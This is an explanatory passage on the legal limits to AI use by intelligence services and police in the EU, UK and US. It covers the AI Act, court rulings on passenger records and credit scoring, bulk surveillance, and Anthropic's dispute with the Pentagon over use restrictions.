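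In the hotline case, a police force in the EU could not score the man just because he resembled past attackers. If officers had found a bomb-making manual and a list of targets in his garage, they could use AI to help assess his role. It is less certain that the chemical purchase would allow this, because an ordinary purchase for cleaning pools has no direct link to a crime. Risk assessments of offenders that go beyond profiling are generally "high-risk" under the Act. The rules for high-risk systems start later than the ban and require human supervisors who can override the output and are aware of automation bias.

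None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use the score that the Act forbids the police to use. If the police used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to them. The exemption reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, but it frees the organisations most likely to want to predict terrorism from the ban.

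The EU's Court of Justice has set more detailed limits on the use of air passengers' booking records. In June 2022 it ruled on a challenge by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, to the system that Germany and other member states use. EU law allows the authorities to compare records with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that the term "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

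The Court was also concerned that passengers cannot effectively challenge a result in court if nobody can work out why a program flagged them. A model that an agency trains once and then freezes might escape the objection to self-learning, because it no longer changes its own criteria, but a complex one could still fail because its matches are impossible to explain.

Staff must review every match individually, using criteria that let them look for evidence both for and against the passenger. In 2025, German staff rejected more than half of the automated matches. The authorities may not rely solely on the automated result to make a decision that harms someone. A judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence.

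In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. That test depends on how much the score influenced the outcome, whereas the British rule for intelligence services depends only on whether somebody could have intervened. The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover national security.

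### The American framework

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework governing agencies' use of the technology. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech. It also required a human to stay involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

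Its rule on machine-written assessments barred agencies from producing and circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output "without sufficient warnings" to the reader. The CIA could therefore have issued a report that nobody had checked, as long as it carried a clear warning. The rule also left a large gap, because a report that an analyst had lightly edited would arguably no longer be based solely on AI output.

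The framework allowed scoring under certain conditions. It classed a system as "high-impact" if the system labelled someone a suspected terrorist or other threat and the label informed decisions about that person's safety or liberty. Agencies using such a system had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against excessive reliance on it. A senior official could waive these requirements.

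The 2024 memorandum's authority became doubtful within three months of its release. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's general order on AI and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind measures taken under it that conflicted with the new policy. The memorandum had been issued under that order, but the revocation did not cancel it automatically, and the administration did not publicly withdraw it during 2025. A president can replace such a document without Congress and keep the replacement secret, so the 2024 text is poor evidence of what American agencies must do in December 2026. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and ODNI's analytic standards do not depend on the memorandum.

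The table compares the main rules. The last row describes the American framework as issued.

| Rules | Flagging material | Scoring a person | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence services | allowed if necessary and proportionate | allowed if necessary and proportionate | a human must have an opportunity to intervene, subject to wide exemptions |
| UK police | allowed if necessary and proportionate | allowed if necessary and proportionate | without meaningful human involvement, extra safeguards normally apply |
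| EU AI Act (police) | mostly allowed | banned if based solely on profiling or personality | supervisors must be able to override high-risk systems |
| EU passenger records | database matches and fixed criteria only | no self-learning criteria | staff must review every match |
| US framework, October 2024 | depends on the use | testing and supervision if it labels someone a threat | human involvement required for some uses, such as nuclear weapons |

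### Does a machine intrude before anyone looks?

Supporters of automated analysis argue that it can protect privacy because a program can discard irrelevant messages before anyone reads them. Critics reply that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself an intrusion, whether or not a person sees it.

In 2019, the High Court heard a challenge by the civil liberties group Liberty to Britain's bulk surveillance powers. The government accepted that obtaining and keeping data interfered with privacy, but argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selected the data for examination. Liberty called this view "dangerous and artificial" and said it contradicted decades of European case law.

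The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and still binds Britain, took a middle position in 2021. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, its Grand Chamber said that privacy rights apply at every stage of bulk interception, but that the interference grows as the process moves from collection towards the analysis of a particular person's messages. On this view, scanning a message and immediately discarding it is a minor interference, while building a profile of its sender is a serious one.

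That position fits AI better than either extreme does, but a machine can build the profile long before a person sees anything. Suppose an agency's analysts can read 500 messages a day. Without AI, they find those 500 by keyword. With AI, a program analyses 10 million messages, draws conclusions about their senders and shows the analysts the 500 that look most important. The analysts still read 500 messages, and probably fewer of them come from people of no interest, but the program may have inferred the religion, health or political views of millions of people.

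How far algorithmic analysis intrudes on privacy depends less on the program's complexity than on what it infers, how long the agency keeps the inference and what the agency does with it. A false inference can do more harm than a true one if it leads to action against the wrong person. Ronja Kniep, whom Babuta and colleagues quote, argued that if storing data already violates privacy, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a keyword search must violate it even more. This does not always follow, because a complex program that deletes its conclusions within a second may intrude less than a simple search whose results stay on file for years.

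Deletion is also more complicated with machine learning. An agency may delete a dataset but keep a model trained on it, and some attacks on a model can reveal whether a particular person was in the training data. Babuta and colleagues say legal scholars disagree about whether such a model is personal data. They think the danger may be smaller for the agencies, which would run their models in secure environments. But a secure environment protects a model only from outsiders, and the agency could still use the model to recover information it was supposed to have deleted.

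Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), writing for the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a structured way for British agencies to assess this kind of intrusion. It covers the data a system takes in, the results it produces and the extent of human inspection. This is more useful than asking whether machines in general intrude less than people. But several systems may each pass the assessment and still reveal a great deal together. Babuta and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to monitor the cumulative effect, which one official review had compared to environmental damage.

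### The call to prohibit some automated decisions

On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of AI in the British intelligence agencies. It concludes that the agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves "serious gaps". The study recommends strengthening some safeguards and prohibiting some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

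The study's account of the law is better supported than its account of how the agencies use AI, which relies on limited public information, practice in other countries and assumptions about what the tools can do. A companion article, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, says that agencies "appear" to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The claim is plausible, but it does not show that any British agency lets a program make a final decision about a person.

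The legal criticism is strongest on data protection, where the certificates and the new definition of an automated decision support it. It needs more qualification on human rights, because the Human Rights Act has no general exemption for intelligence services and the proportionality test applies to them. However, the test is hard to enforce for people who do not know that an agency has analysed their data.

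A ban on entirely automated decisions would also need to define them better than the law does now. If Parliament kept the "opportunity" test, an agency could comply by adding an approval button. The police standard of meaningful involvement would be harder to evade, particularly if the Commissioner could inspect review times and rejection rates.

The UK government has long maintained that oversight is already strong. Its earlier paper, *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework*, describes the independent oversight as "unprecedented". Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, was less complacent at a 2025 event on public attitudes to machine intrusion. Computer Weekly reported that he said developments in AI were "transforming our public authorities" and spoke of "new and growing challenges".

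Some pressure for new law comes from Parliament. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee of MPs and peers described the existing law as "patchy and confused". Its inquiry covered AI across society, so a bill based on the report could still exempt the intelligence services, as the EU's AI Act does.

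### When a supplier sets the limits

Where the law leaves a gap, a company can try to fill it by contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

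The courts have so far given mixed answers. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

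The government reasonably worries about depending on a supplier that might change or withdraw a system during an operation. Voters cannot remove a company's managers if they misjudge which uses to allow. But a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside checks on a secret programme, and it comes before the harm, whereas a tribunal usually acts years later.

A contract also protects only the people it covers, and Anthropic's condition on surveillance covered only Americans. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, from March 2026, accuses AI companies with military contracts of treating their non-American users as "acceptable collateral". Those users would have to rely on their own countries' laws, which may exempt the agencies watching them.
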